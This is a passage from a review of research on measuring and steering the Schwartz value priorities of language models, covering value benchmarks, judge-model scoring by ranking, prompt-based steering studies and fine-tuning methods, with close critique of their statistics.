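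Yuanyi Ren and colleagues built ValueBench in 2024 to cover more values and to include open-ended answers. According to *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026), it contains 44 psychological inventories and 453 value dimensions. ValueBench also tests whether a model understands values, separately from which ones it favours. But its material comes from standard questionnaires and a language model labels the answers, so it shares some of the weaknesses of both methods.

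### Labelled text

To score ordinary writing, researchers need texts already labelled with the values they express, to train a classifier or check a judge model. Two collections are widely used. ValueNet has about 21,000 descriptions of social behaviour, each labelled with a value and whether the text supports or opposes it. ValueEval, also called Touché after the workshop series that hosts it, began with arguments and now includes a version with about 74,000 sentences labelled for the nineteen values.

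Yeste and Rosso report that about half of the sentences in the collection express at least one value, and that the share expressing a particular value ranges from 8.6% for societal security to 0.24% for humility. A classifier is therefore trained on few examples of humility, so its scores are a poor guide to whether steering another value has affected humility.

The labels also record whether a sentence shows a value being attained or constrained. Yeste and Rosso merged the two, so a sentence about a ban on protests could count towards self-direction as much as one about winning the right to protest. Such scores measure how often a value comes up, so a steered model could score high on tradition by attacking it.

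Han and colleagues doubt the value labels in ValueNet and FULCRA, a set of conversations that a language model had labelled with Schwartz's values. They took 20 texts from each. About 40 people responded to each text, saying whether they would act or reply that way, and also filled in the 21-item values questionnaire. Only one ValueNet text and two FULCRA texts clearly appealed more to people who held the labelled value. One ValueNet text about buying gifts from Amazon Prime was labelled universalism, but people who valued universalism were less likely to endorse it.

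These percentages are imprecise. With only 20 texts, the true share for ValueNet could be as high as 25%. With 40 raters, a correlation must reach about .31 to be statistically significant, so the test would miss many weaker ones.

The value a reader sees in a text can also differ from the values of the people who agree with it. "Wear a seat belt" expresses security, but almost everyone agrees with it, so agreement doesn't identify the people who value security most. If steering aims to make the text express security, the reader's judgement is at least as relevant as who agrees with the text.

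### Value Portrait

Han and colleagues built their own benchmark around agreement. They started with about 1.1 million questions from four sources: two collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the Dear Abby advice column. Automatic filters and a manual review reduced these to 104 questions, 26 from each source. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then wrote five different answers to each question, which gave 520 question-and-answer pairs.

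To link the pairs to values, Han and colleagues recruited 681 people, who completed the 21-item values questionnaire. An average of 46 people rated each pair on the questionnaire's six-point scale, according to how similar the answer was to their own thoughts. A pair became a security item, for example, if people with higher security scores gave it higher ratings, with a statistically significant correlation of at least .3.

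To test a model, the researchers show it the pairs and ask the same question about similarity. They average its answers over six versions of the prompt, three of which reverse the order of the options, because wording and order affect the result. They then average the items for each value and center the scores.

This procedure found 549 correlations, positive and negative, between pairs and values. But it tested 5,200 combinations (520 pairs times ten values), and with 46 raters about 4% of unrelated combinations would pass the threshold by chance. That is roughly 220, so as many as two in five of the correlations found could be accidental.

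Some of the links are hard to explain. One answer advises a lonely person to contact family and old friends. It correlated at +.49 with achievement and +.37 with power, but at −.34 with benevolence. An answer describing love as emotional connection and shared experience appealed more to people who valued power and less to those who valued universalism. These results may reveal something that a reader would miss, but they could also be accidental.

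Han and colleagues point out that the links follow the circle. When a pair correlated strongly with two values, the values were on average 1.59 steps apart if the correlations had the same direction and 3.54 steps apart if the directions differed. However, this pattern is weak evidence that the items are valid. Because the raters' own value scores already follow the circle, a pair that correlates with security by chance will tend to correlate with security's neighbours too.

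The benchmark's internal consistency looks better. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent ratings are across the items for one value, ranged from .76 for tradition to .96 for power across the tested models. This is only partly reassuring, because alpha also rises if some models simply rate everything higher than others do.

Han and colleagues first told GPT-4o to write the answers as someone deeply guided by a particular value, without naming the value. Of 80 such answers, only nine appealed clearly to people who held the intended value. The answer written for power advised the lonely person to seek out influential circles and raise their social standing. Han and colleagues considered this answer forced and exaggerated, but a judge model would probably give it a high score for power. A steering method can therefore score well with a judge model and still produce text that people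 with the target value do not recognise as their own view.

Han and colleagues tested 44 models in early 2025. Most scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction and low on tradition, power and achievement, which is close to the average human order in the 49-group study. Some profiles were nearly flat. Claude 3.5 Haiku's ten scores all fell between −0.03 and +0.07, which could mean that its priorities are balanced or just that it answered every item similarly. The researchers also used the benchmark to score GPT-4o after steering it with prompts.

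### Judge models and direct ratings

Most steering studies involve scoring thousands of free-form answers, which is too many for people to read. Researchers use a judge model instead, and often ask it to rate how strongly a text supports or opposes a value.

Kim and colleagues measured how much ratings of a text's values depend on which model does the rating. They took 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value and had several models score them from −10 (strong opposition) to +10 (strong support). For 48% of the texts, one model scored the text as supporting the value and another scored it as opposing the value. Rewording the request also moved the average rating by 3.6 points.

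They instead have the judge rank texts, because models agree less on how many points a text deserves than on which of two texts supports a value more strongly. The judge receives the new response with reference texts whose scores are already known, and ranks them all.

A Plackett–Luce model turns these rankings into a score. It gives each text a strength, θ, and treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the first text from the whole set, the second from those that remain, and so on, and stronger texts are more likely to be picked early. For k texts, where θ₁ is the strength of the text in first place, the probability of a ranking is:

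P(ranking) = ∏ⱼ₌₁ᵏ exp(θⱼ) / [exp(θⱼ) + exp(θⱼ₊₁) + … + exp(θₖ)]

Suppose the value is security and there are two reference texts. Text A advises checking the locks every night and has exp(θ) = 4. Text B is a pasta recipe with exp(θ) = 1. The new response has an unknown exp(θ), called w, and the judge ranks it between them. The probability of the order A, response, B is:

4 / (4 + w + 1) × w / (w + 1)

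This probability is .33 if w is 1, .38 if w is 2, .36 if w is 4 and .27 if w is 8. It is highest when w is √5, or about 2.24. The response therefore has a strength of 0.80, between the pasta recipe at 0 and text A at 1.39.

A single ranking gives only a rough estimate, since w = 2 and w = 4 fit almost equally well. In the steering experiments, Kim and colleagues ranked each response against five reference texts chosen to cover the whole scale, and repeated this three times with the same judge, Gemma-3-27B. They then converted the estimated strength to a score between −10 and +10.

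If the response came first in every ranking, the formula would push w up without limit, so the researchers restrict the score to roughly the range of the reference texts. Steering a response beyond the strongest reference text therefore barely changes its score.

The reference scores come from rankings too. Five models repeatedly ranked the 10,000 texts for each value, and Kim and colleagues fitted the same formula to the results. Seven models then checked for implausible scores, and people reviewed the cases that at least two models flagged.

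| Measure | Direct ratings | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Texts whose score changed sign between judges | 48% | 29% |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest judge | 7.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Average change when the prompt was reworded | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Agreement with ValueNet on support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with ValueNet on which text is stronger | 77.4% | 84.2% |

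Rankings did better on every measure. The two rows measured in points may exaggerate the advantage, because any method that scores most texts near zero will show smaller gaps. It is harder to explain the difference in sign changes or the closer agreement with ValueNet this way, even if ValueNet's labels have faults. In a separate study with 25 people, the ranking-based scores of the reference texts differed from human ratings by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 points for four models that rated the texts directly.

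Even so, judges still disagreed about the sign for 29% of texts. Ranking removes differences in how judges use a scale, much as centering does for human respondents, but it can't remove a mistake all the judges share. If every judge reads concern for strangers as kindness to friends, their rankings will be wrong even though they agree.

### Confusing one value with its neighbour

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested for this kind of mistake. They gave models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values, and asked which three values each text most clearly expressed. The prompt named the values without defining them. The main results cover 20 models.

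The first choice was correct 68.3% of the time, and the correct value was among the three choices 89.2% of the time. Gemma-4-26B did best, with 85.9% of its first choices correct. The top three models are open models with 14 to 27 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may make fewer errors.

Neighbouring values accounted for 50.9% of the wrong answers, and opposite values for 6.4%. If the models had made the same number of errors and used each wrong label as often as they did, but without regard to the text, these figures would have been 24.4% and 10.8%. The models therefore tended to confuse values that are close together on the circle, as Schwartz's comparison with colours would suggest.

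Many of the confusions run mainly in one direction:

| Value in the text | Value the models chose | How often | Reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

Chetvergov and colleagues read the texts that at least half of the models had got wrong in the same way. They found that the models often treated a demand for everyone's welfare as care for particular people, and tended to treat obedience to a rule as concern for the safety it produces.

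These errors could create false spillover. Suppose steering makes a model write 100 more texts about universalism and changes nothing else. An average judge from this study would label about 48 of them universalism and 30 benevolence. Benevolence would seem to rise more than half as much as universalism, while few of the texts would be labeled with values from the opposite side of the circle. An experimenter could easily mistake this for support for Schwartz's theory.

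A researcher can check whether the judge is causing the apparent spillover by steering towards benevolence instead. The same judge would label only about three of 100 new benevolence texts as universalism. If the spillover appears in only one direction, and that direction matches the judge's known errors, it probably comes from the judge.

The researcher would need to measure those errors for the judge being used, because they vary widely between judges. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B made the reverse error on 66% of stimulation texts. Combining the ten values into the four higher-order groups raises accuracy only to 82%, because more than half of the errors cross a group boundary, and the models still overstate openness to change by 4.9 percentage points.

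The correct answers in this study also came from models. Chetvergov and colleagues used texts that ValueLlama, a model trained to measure values, and GPT-4.1-mini had labelled the same way. The two models agreed on only about a third of the 43,165 texts they both labelled, so the test consists of unusually clear cases.

Two people then independently labelled each selected text and agreed 62.4% of the time. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the texts, which can express more than one value. But on the 611 texts where both people confirmed the label, the models were still only 70.6% accurate, and all the main confusions remained.

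### Building the circle into a classifier

If errors follow the structure of the circle, building that structure into a classifier might reduce them. Most classifiers treat the values as unrelated labels. For instance, *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, a 2026 study of political texts, uses the circle only as an illustration for the reader.

Yeste and Rosso tried two ways of adding Schwartz's circle to DeBERTa. The first added a training penalty for assigning probability to values far from the correct one on the circle. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which combines missed labels and false alarms for each value and averages across values, so rare values count as much as common ones. The score was .293 without the circle and .296 with it, a difference within the normal variation between training runs. A penalty based on a random order of the values did about as well,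 at .295.

The second way kept the trained classifier unchanged but selected its final labels with a scoring rule that favoured combinations of neighbouring values and discouraged combinations of opposites. Macro-F1 again hardly changed, partly because Yeste and Rosso had chosen settings that preserved it. But the wrong labels fitted the circle better, on a combined measure that fell from .563 to .548 (lower is better). Rules based on random orders of the values, or on an order derived from which values occur together in the data, barely changed this measure.

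The true order of the values carries information about which labels belong together, but using it made the labels tidier without making them more accurate. The scoring rule changed the labels of only about 2.5% of sentences.

Such a rule could bias tests of spillover because it makes the classifier less likely to report tradition and stimulation in the same text. Scores from steered text could then fit the circle slightly better than the text itself does. A fair test needs a classifier or judge without the circle built in.

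### Five factors from the models' own text

All of these measures assume that Schwartz's values are the right categories for a language model. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead derived categories from what models write. They adapted the old idea from personality research that the differences people care about end up as words in their language.

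The researchers began with a large collection of text that models had generated. One model extracted short statements that implied a value, such as a preference for a creative job over a highly structured one. A second model named the values behind each statement, and the researchers removed near-duplicates, keeping the more frequent name. They then measured these values in the output of 33 models, each under 21 prompts that steered it towards particular values, which gave 693 test subjects. Finally, they used principal component analysis to group values that tended to rise and fall together across the subjects.

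The analysis produced five factors. Social responsibility includes equity, empathy and teamwork, and risk-taking includes boldness and adventure. Rule-following covers order and prudence, self-competence covers confidence and achievement, and rationality covers objectivity and logic.

Much of this already appears in Schwartz's theory. Risk-taking and rule-following correlate at −.55, which resembles the opposition between openness to change and conservation. Rationality is close to the objectivity category that Kiesel and colleagues added to Schwartz's nineteen values, so two separate projects found that his list left out careful reasoning.

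The clearest difference is that self-competence and social responsibility correlate at +.16, whereas Schwartz's theory puts achievement and benevolence on opposite sides of the circle. The correlation could be positive because some models express more of every value, so it doesn't show that the two values don't conflict.

Ye and colleagues compared the two systems on how well each fitted the measurements, how well it predicted which of two models was safer, and how a model behaved after training towards a target set of values drawn from human preferences.

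| Test | Schwartz's four groups | Schwartz's ten values | Five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit: comparative fit index (higher is better) | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Fit: RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy of safety prediction | 81% ± 15 | 74% ± 16 | 87% ± 9 |
| Harmlessness after training | not tested | −1.40 | −1.26 |
| Helpfulness after training | not tested | 2.13 | 2.16 |

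The results support the five factors less strongly than Ye and colleagues conclude. The two fit indices rank the systems differently, and no system comes near the usual standards of about 0.90 or higher for the comparative fit index and 0.08 or lower for RMSEA. The five factors also had an advantage because the researchers derived them from half of the data and tested them on the other half, which came from the same collection of models and prompts. For Schwartz's system, they instead assigned the same words to his values by similarity of meaning.

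The ranges overlap heavily on safety. The ten values predicted worse than the four groups, even though the groups are combinations of the ten and contain less information. This is probably because a classifier with ten inputs needs more data than one with four or five. If so, the five factors' advantage over the ten values comes partly from having fewer numbers to fit.

The training results differ by 0.14 for harmlessness and 0.03 for helpfulness, and Ye and colleagues give no margin of error for either. They describe their result as the "lowest harmlessness", but −1.26 is the highest figure in their table, so this is presumably a wording error. The comparison supports adding rationality to the values that steering studies measure, but it is too weak to justify replacing Schwartz's categories, especially as no human data support the five factors.

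### Ranking under the same constraint

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared people and models using a Q-sort, a task in which each participant sorts statements into columns of fixed size. This forces trade-offs because nobody can rate everything as important. The researchers wrote 140 moral statements covering all parts of the nineteen-value circle. Participants put 8 in the top column, 12 in the next, and so on, with 28 in the middle column and 8 in the bottom one.

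Thirty-five people from 22 countries did the task. Their sorts fell into three shared viewpoints, which the researchers named empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. Twelve models then ranked the same statements, and a fixed rule assigned the statements to the same columns based on those rankings. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperature settings, which control how random its output is, for 240 sorts in total.

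Zheng and colleagues made one map of the statements from the three human viewpoints and another from each model's repeated sorts, then measured how closely each model's map matched the human one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-5.1 scored highest, at .37. A model's consistency did not predict its score, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below .07 even though it gave almost the same ranking every time.

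The human and model maps measure different things, so low scores like these do not necessarily mean that models organise values differently from people. The human map shows how people with different outlooks disagree, whereas the model map shows how one model's answers vary when it repeats the task, which may be little more than noise. A closer human equivalent of the model map would be one person sorting the statements ten times.

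Two Qwen models gave identical rankings in all ten runs at both temperatures. Their scores are undefined because there was no variation to map. Identical rankings could reflect firm priorities, but a model that copied the order of the list would also produce them.

The researchers also made a simpler comparison between each model's average ranking and the closest human viewpoint. The typical correlation was .14 and the highest was .33, so the models' priorities differed from those of the 35 people. However, when Zheng and colleagues reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the two wordings correlated at only .10 at the lower temperature and .30 at the higher one. Because wording alone can change rankings this much, a steering study that uses them needs to show that its effect is larger than that of a neutral change to the prompt.

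## Steering by instruction

The simplest way to steer a language model is to add an instruction to its prompt. The instruction can give a value's name alone, add a definition, describe a role that implies the value, or request it at a certain strength. An early test found that names alone did not work. More recent models follow most instructions about values, although the effect is far weaker for some models and some values.

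### A negative result from 2024

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested whether naming a value changes a model's answers to the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. For each item, the model chose between "like me" and "not like me". The researchers added a sentence telling the model to answer according to a named value, then measured how much the probability of its answer changed. The item about being creative belongs to self-direction, so naming self-direction should have changed the answer more than naming universalism did.

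Moore and colleagues ranked the names by the size of their effect. The related name scored 0 if every other name had a larger effect and 11 if it had the largest. Scores should have clustered near 11, but unrelated names generally had more influence. The researchers concluded that none of the tested models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, could be steered to Schwartz's values. They added that the models might still encode values in some way the test had not measured.

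Part of this result may come from the measure, which counts a change towards either answer as an effect. Suppose a model already gives "like me" a probability of .95 for the item about creativity. Adding "self-direction" can raise that by .05 at most. Adding "conformity" might raise the probability of "not like me" from .05 to .70, an effect of .65. Conformity would then outrank self-direction, even though the model had followed both instructions sensibly. Schwartz's theory predicts large effects from opposing values, so a low rank for the related name is weak evidence that a model cannot be steered. A better test checks whether the answer moves in the intended direction.

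### Ten models in value conflicts

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made that check with newer models in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*. They put each model in situations where serving one value means sacrificing another, using 12 pairs of opposing values on Schwartz's circle. Four pairs set power or achievement against universalism or benevolence, and eight set an openness value against a conservation value.

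For each pair of values, the researchers wrote three scenario templates, one each from public, professional and personal life. One template sets power against universalism by describing a country that plans a dam that would secure its energy supply but cause droughts downstream. Another sets achievement against benevolence by describing an athlete close to a world record who sees a rival collapse.

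Each of the 36 templates had eight versions. One asked neutrally what the people involved should do, two gave the model opposing roles, and one demanded an immediate choice in an emergency. The other four invited praise or criticism of one of the two values. Each version had five questions, for a total of 1,440. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, answered all of them.

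GPT-4o, the judge model, rated each answer from 1 to 6 on how closely it resembled the answer of someone guided by the value, and the researchers centered the ratings on each model's average. In a sample of 150 answers, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at .75 with those of three human raters, whose ratings correlated at .76 with one another.

In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, a role that favoured the value raised its score relative to the neutral version, and a role that favoured the opposing value lowered it. On average, the target value scored 1.68 above the model's overall average under the favourable role and 0.78 below it under the opposing one. Four of the seven exceptions involved universalism, which those models already expressed so strongly that a role could hardly raise it further.

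The count of 93 records the direction of the change but not its size, which varied widely. The scores for power show how differently models responded to the same roles:

| Model | Role favouring power | No role | Role opposing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.42 | −1.95 | −1.98 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | −0.59 | −1.66 | −1.76 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | +0.63 | −1.77 | −1.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +2.42 | −1.41 | −1.91 |

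All four models moved in the intended direction. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao still scored below their own averages when playing someone who wanted power, while Gemini scored far above its average.

The role descriptions also come close to naming the value. In the dam scenario, the model plays a strategist "focused on maximizing state power", and one role in the athlete scenario puts compassion ahead of victory. These roles don't show that a plain job title, such as nurse or soldier, would steer the model toward a value.

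Zhang and colleagues also tried an explicit instruction on two of the models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max. They told each model to act as someone governed by a "single supreme principle", then gave the target value's name and definition. The target value ranked first among the ten in all 20 cases. It had already ranked first in two of them, but power rose from ninth place in one model and tenth in the other, and hedonism rose from tenth and ninth, respectively. Because the wording is so extreme, the result is weak evidence of how these models would respond to a milder request.

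Models may not need instruction tuning to follow a role. In a smaller comparison, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B both showed the expected order of scores. The comparison covered only one model family, so other models may not share this ability.

### Pressure and criticism

The emergency version of each scenario forbade compromise and warned that delay would cause disaster. It gave no instruction about values, but it still changed the models' priorities. Compared with the neutral version, security rose in all ten models, by an average of 0.58, and achievement rose in nine. Hedonism fell in all ten, while tradition and stimulation each fell in nine. Zhang and colleagues also gave Qwen3-Max a milder prompt that did not mention disaster, which is an obvious reason to favour security. The model's priorities shifted in a similar pattern, with a correlation of .74 between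 the two shifts.

The researchers did not test the emergency and the roles together, so it is unclear whether a model would keep following an instructed value in an emergency. Someone steering a model towards tradition or hedonism should at least expect an urgent situation to push it away from that value.

The prompts that invited criticism asked the model to assess the claim that prioritising a value can hinder progress or cause harm. GPT-4o rated the attitude in each answer from −2 (strong rejection) to +2 (strong defence). Six values (stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, conformity and tradition) received negative average ratings in every model. Self-direction (+0.57 on average) and universalism (+0.79) stayed at or above zero in every model. Benevolence (+0.24) and security (+0.03) fell in between. Power and conformity averaged slightly below zero even when the prompt invited praise.

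Zhang and colleagues describe the values that withstood criticism as comparatively protected, but this protection did not extend to role-play. When Gemini 3 Pro played a character opposed to universalism, its score for that value fell from 1.92 to −2.01. A model can therefore defend a value when asked to assess it but argue against it when playing a role, so testing only one of these responses would give a wrong estimate of how far the model can be steered.

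A questionnaire would also have misrepresented how values rank in the models' choices. Tradition and benevolence ranked higher in the neutral conflicts than in answers to the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire for all ten models, and conformity ranked lower for nine. Some of this difference may come from which values were paired. Benevolence is paired only with power and achievement, which models tend to rate low, so it wins more easily than it might against security or universalism.

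These results cannot test the circle, because the study takes its conflicts from the circle. A role that argues for power in the dam scenario also argues against universalism, so the opposite value falls by design. GPT-4o scored only the two values in each conflict, so it is unknown whether raising power also raised its neighbours, achievement and security. Each answer also counts towards both values, so the 100 combinations of model and value are not independent tests.

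### Scoring a prompt that names a value

The explicit instruction above included a definition, but Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, tested a value's name alone in everyday conversation. Their procedure can score any candidate prompt. They gave 1,000 dialogues to Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, a small open model without the usual safeguards. For each dialogue, the model wrote one reply to a plain request for a short response and others to a request that also named a value. A classifier trained on ValueNet checked whether the target value was present in the conversation before and after the reply.

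The score depends on four counts:

S = gained + retained − lost − 0.5 × absent

A dialogue counts as gained if the value appears only after the reply, retained if it is present both before and after it, lost if it disappears, and absent if it never appears. When the prompt named self-direction, the counts were 550 gained, 292 retained, 18 lost and 140 absent, so S = 550 + 292 − 18 − 70 = 754.

The researchers then rescale S so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best. Self-direction was present in 310 of the original dialogues and missing from the other 690. The worst result is to lose it in all 310 and never gain it in the rest, which gives −310 − 345 = −655. The best is 1,000. The final score is (754 + 655) / (1,000 + 655), or 0.85, compared with 0.39 for the plain request.

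Naming the value raised the average score across all ten values from 0.57 to 0.83. Self-direction improved most, by 0.46, and conformity least, by 0.10. Universalism improved by only 0.12, but it had started at 0.81. The share of conversations with the target value after the reply, a simpler measure, rose by a similar amount, from 55% to 82%.

This suggests that a name can be enough to steer a model, but the measurement is imprecise. The classifier's F1 score on labelled test data was only 0.66, and Abbo and Belpaeme scored each reply only for its target value. Asking for any value might make replies more emphatic, which could lead the classifier to detect several values in them. Moore and colleagues guarded against this by comparing related names with unrelated ones. Scoring every reply for all ten values would provide the same safeguard and also check the direction of the effect. Abbo and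 Belpaeme suggest studying the effect on other values.

### Requesting a value at a given strength

An instruction can also specify how strongly to hold or reject a value. Kim and colleagues adapted a prompt that Rozen and colleagues had used to anchor a model to one value. The adapted prompt described a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects a given value, then defined that value. Ten models answered 500 questions with and without the instruction. The researchers scored the answers with their ranking method, then subtracted the score of each model's answer without the instruction from the score of its answer with it.

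If models followed these requests accurately, the four strengths would produce four evenly graded changes. Instead, the models fell into four groups:

| Response | Models | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Phi-4, Claude 4 Sonnet | Almost no change in values such as benevolence, even when told to reject them strongly |
| Weak | Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b | Some change when asked for more of a value, little when asked for less |
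| Moderate | GPT-4.1, Mistral Small 3.1 | Medium-sized changes in both directions |
| Strong | Grok-4, Gemma-3-27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4-32B | Large changes, including large drops in universalism and benevolence |

Gemma-3-27B was also the judge model, so its own result is the least independent of the ten.

Kim and colleagues' sample answers show that a steering effect can be small because the model refuses, compromises or misunderstands the instruction. One prompt described a person who strongly rejects the well-being of people close to them, then asked whether to give money to charity or keep it for a luxury. Gemini and Grok chose the luxury. Claude declined to play the role, and Phi-4 suggested splitting the money. Qwen3 gave the money to charity and presented this as a way of acting against the people close to it. The score alone does not distinguish these causes.

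Grok's answer also went beyond the request. It included the argument that someone who rejects the people closest to them has no reason to help strangers. This looks like spillover from benevolence to universalism, its neighbour on the circle, though it is only one answer.

The models refused more often as the requests became more negative. Claude and gpt-oss refused comparatively often, and Grok refused the least or nearly the least. For universalism and benevolence, Phi-4 also had one of the lowest refusal rates, although it was about as hard to steer as Claude.

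The effect of instructions also depended on the value. They raised hedonism scores but were less effective at lowering them. Security scores mostly moved down, because the models' ordinary answers already scored high on that value. Conformity barely moved in either direction, and it also improved least in Abbo and Belpaeme's test.

Models may still be able to express conformity. In the conflicts designed by Zhang and colleagues, switching between opposing roles changed conformity by about 2.7 points, slightly more than the average of 2.5 across all ten values. Those scenarios made social rules one side of the choice, whereas an ordinary question may offer little opportunity to conform. However, Kim and colleagues found that steering worked about as well on questions unrelated to the target value as on related ones, which counts against this explanation. They did not report that comparison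 separately for conformity.

The same models also received a less direct instruction, which replaced the description with three short texts that a user had supposedly written or agreed with, chosen to match the requested strength. This is a step towards prompts built from a user's whole profile. The texts reduced the most extreme changes and produced some movement in values that had barely responded before, while the order of the models stayed roughly the same.

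An instruction can also lose its effect over time. Kim and colleagues told Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B at the start of a conversation to either strongly support or strongly reject benevolence, and did not repeat the instruction during 100 turns. In both cases the answers gradually drifted back towards neutral, slightly faster for rejection. A single-question test will therefore overestimate how well one opening instruction works in a long conversation.

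### From prompted values to human-like behaviour

A model that follows an instruction to be benevolent may still differ from a benevolent person in ways the instruction doesn't cover. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) looked for such differences in seven models, using more than five million questions. Their prompt asked the model to imagine being a person who "greatly values" one of Schwartz's ten values, and described that value in a sentence based on his definitions.

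The researchers first asked the models whether they agreed with statements about politics, ethics and personality, then combined the results into the four higher-order groups of values. Prompts for conservation and self-enhancement led to more agreement with conservative political statements than prompts for the other two groups, in line with research on people. Opposing groups also produced opposing patterns of agreement across the full set of statements. These patterns were less consistent when the prompt contained only the value's name, so including the definition seems to help. The lack of definitions may be another reason for the poor results with names in 2024.

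Next, Yehudai and colleagues gave the models the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. To compare the results with human surveys, they simulated a population by mixing answers given under different value prompts. In the most successful mix, the share for each value came from research on people. In that research, 53% of people had no single dominant value, so the model answered without a value prompt for that share. The resulting maps of the ten values resembled the human map, with an average similarity of .83 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Giving all ten prompts equal shares produced .79.

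Word matching could explain part of this result, as it's a risk with any questionnaire given to an instructed model. For example, the prompt for tradition mentions being humble and devout, and two of the questionnaire's four tradition items ask about those same qualities.

Questions about behaviour overlap less with the prompts. The researchers used five measures and calculated how strongly each of the ten values correlated with each behaviour. They then compared this pattern of correlations with the one found in people:

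| Measure | What it asks | Average match with the human pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Charity game | Whether to keep 15 shekels or give them up so that a partner and a good cause each receive 15 | .78 |
| Everyday behaviour | How often the respondent did each of 85 things in the past year | .73 |
| Big Five | Personality traits such as extraversion | .64 |
| Donations | How likely the respondent is to give to nine kinds of cause | .45 |
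| Prosocialness | How often the respondent helps, shares and cares for others | .39 |

The prompted values therefore carried over to behaviour somewhat, but unevenly. Llama-3-8B showed no match on prosocialness (−.04), while Qwen3-235B reached .60. Qwen3-235B also had the best average across the five measures, .68, but the same paper later reports .56 without explaining the difference, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

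Almost all the matches were statistically significant, but the test is weak. Yehudai and colleagues drew 100 random samples from the models' answers and treated them as independent observations, and with enough such samples even a tiny match would be significant. The sizes of the matches are more informative, but they depend on the quality of the human data. The human pattern for the charity game, where the match was closest, comes from only 46 business students in Israel.

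When the researchers replaced the instruction with a values questionnaire that a prompted model had already filled in, the average match fell from .59 to .42. However, Llama-3-70B and both GPT-OSS models did about as well with the completed questionnaire as with the instruction, so some models can infer a value from examples alone.

All five measures record what a model writes about behaviour. The models had not actually done any of the 85 everyday things in the past year, and they gave up no money in the charity game. The results support using value prompts to simulate survey respondents, with more confidence for some questions than for others. They do not show whether a model told to value benevolence would give users more help with a real task.

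## Steering by training

Training builds value priorities into a model's weights, so they don't depend on an instruction whose effect can fade during a long conversation. Researchers have trained models on arguments and, in one experiment, on survey ratings alone. Training on the ratings also changed moral judgements for most values, but not for conformity. Another study found that models trained on value profiles produced more toxic text.

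### What training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a prompt and the exact answer it should produce. Training reduces the loss, a number that is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. Suppose the model has to rate the importance of obeying rules from 1 to 6, and the researcher wants the answer 1. If the model gives "1" a probability of .05, the loss is −ln(.05), or about 3.0. If training raises the probability to .80, the loss falls to about 0.2. The loss measures only the probability of that answer to that prompt, so researchers have to test separately whether the model has become less conformist in other situations.

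Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It compares the model with a frozen copy made before training:

loss = −ln σ(β × (gain of preferred response − gain of rejected response))

A response's gain is the logarithm of its probability under the model minus the logarithm of its probability under the frozen copy. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the comparison counts. Suppose the preferred response has become twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. The gains are then +0.69 and −0.69, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two gains, it can also fall when both responses become less likely.

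Most of the studies below reduce computation with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a smaller set of extra ones, called an adapter. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two narrow matrices to it, and their width is called the rank. The two matrices contain about 65,500 trainable numbers at rank 8 and about 2.1 million at rank 256. Researchers can keep one copy of the model and swap adapters, but each adapter in these studies holds a single value profile.

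The target scores determine the training examples, so the profile can't be adjusted directly once training ends. Raising the security score from 4 to 5, for example, takes new examples and another training run. Later training can still disturb the profile. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that the values of Olmo-3, an open model, changed over the usual stages of training after pretraining, and that the model became less safe after DPO.

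### Value injection

In *From Values to Opinions*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B on full profiles of the ten values to predict a group's opinions from its values. They clustered the survey answers of 54,763 Europeans into 100 typical profiles, added the average profiles of 28 countries, and trained a separate adapter on each of the 128 profiles.

The training examples came from ValueEval's labelled arguments. One profile scores tradition at 4.2, security at 3.1 and self-direction at 2.1. In the first of two tasks, the model learned which arguments a person with this profile would make, defined as those in which every value expressed scores at least 3. An argument that expresses tradition and security therefore begins "I would say", while one that expresses tradition and self-direction begins "I would not say".

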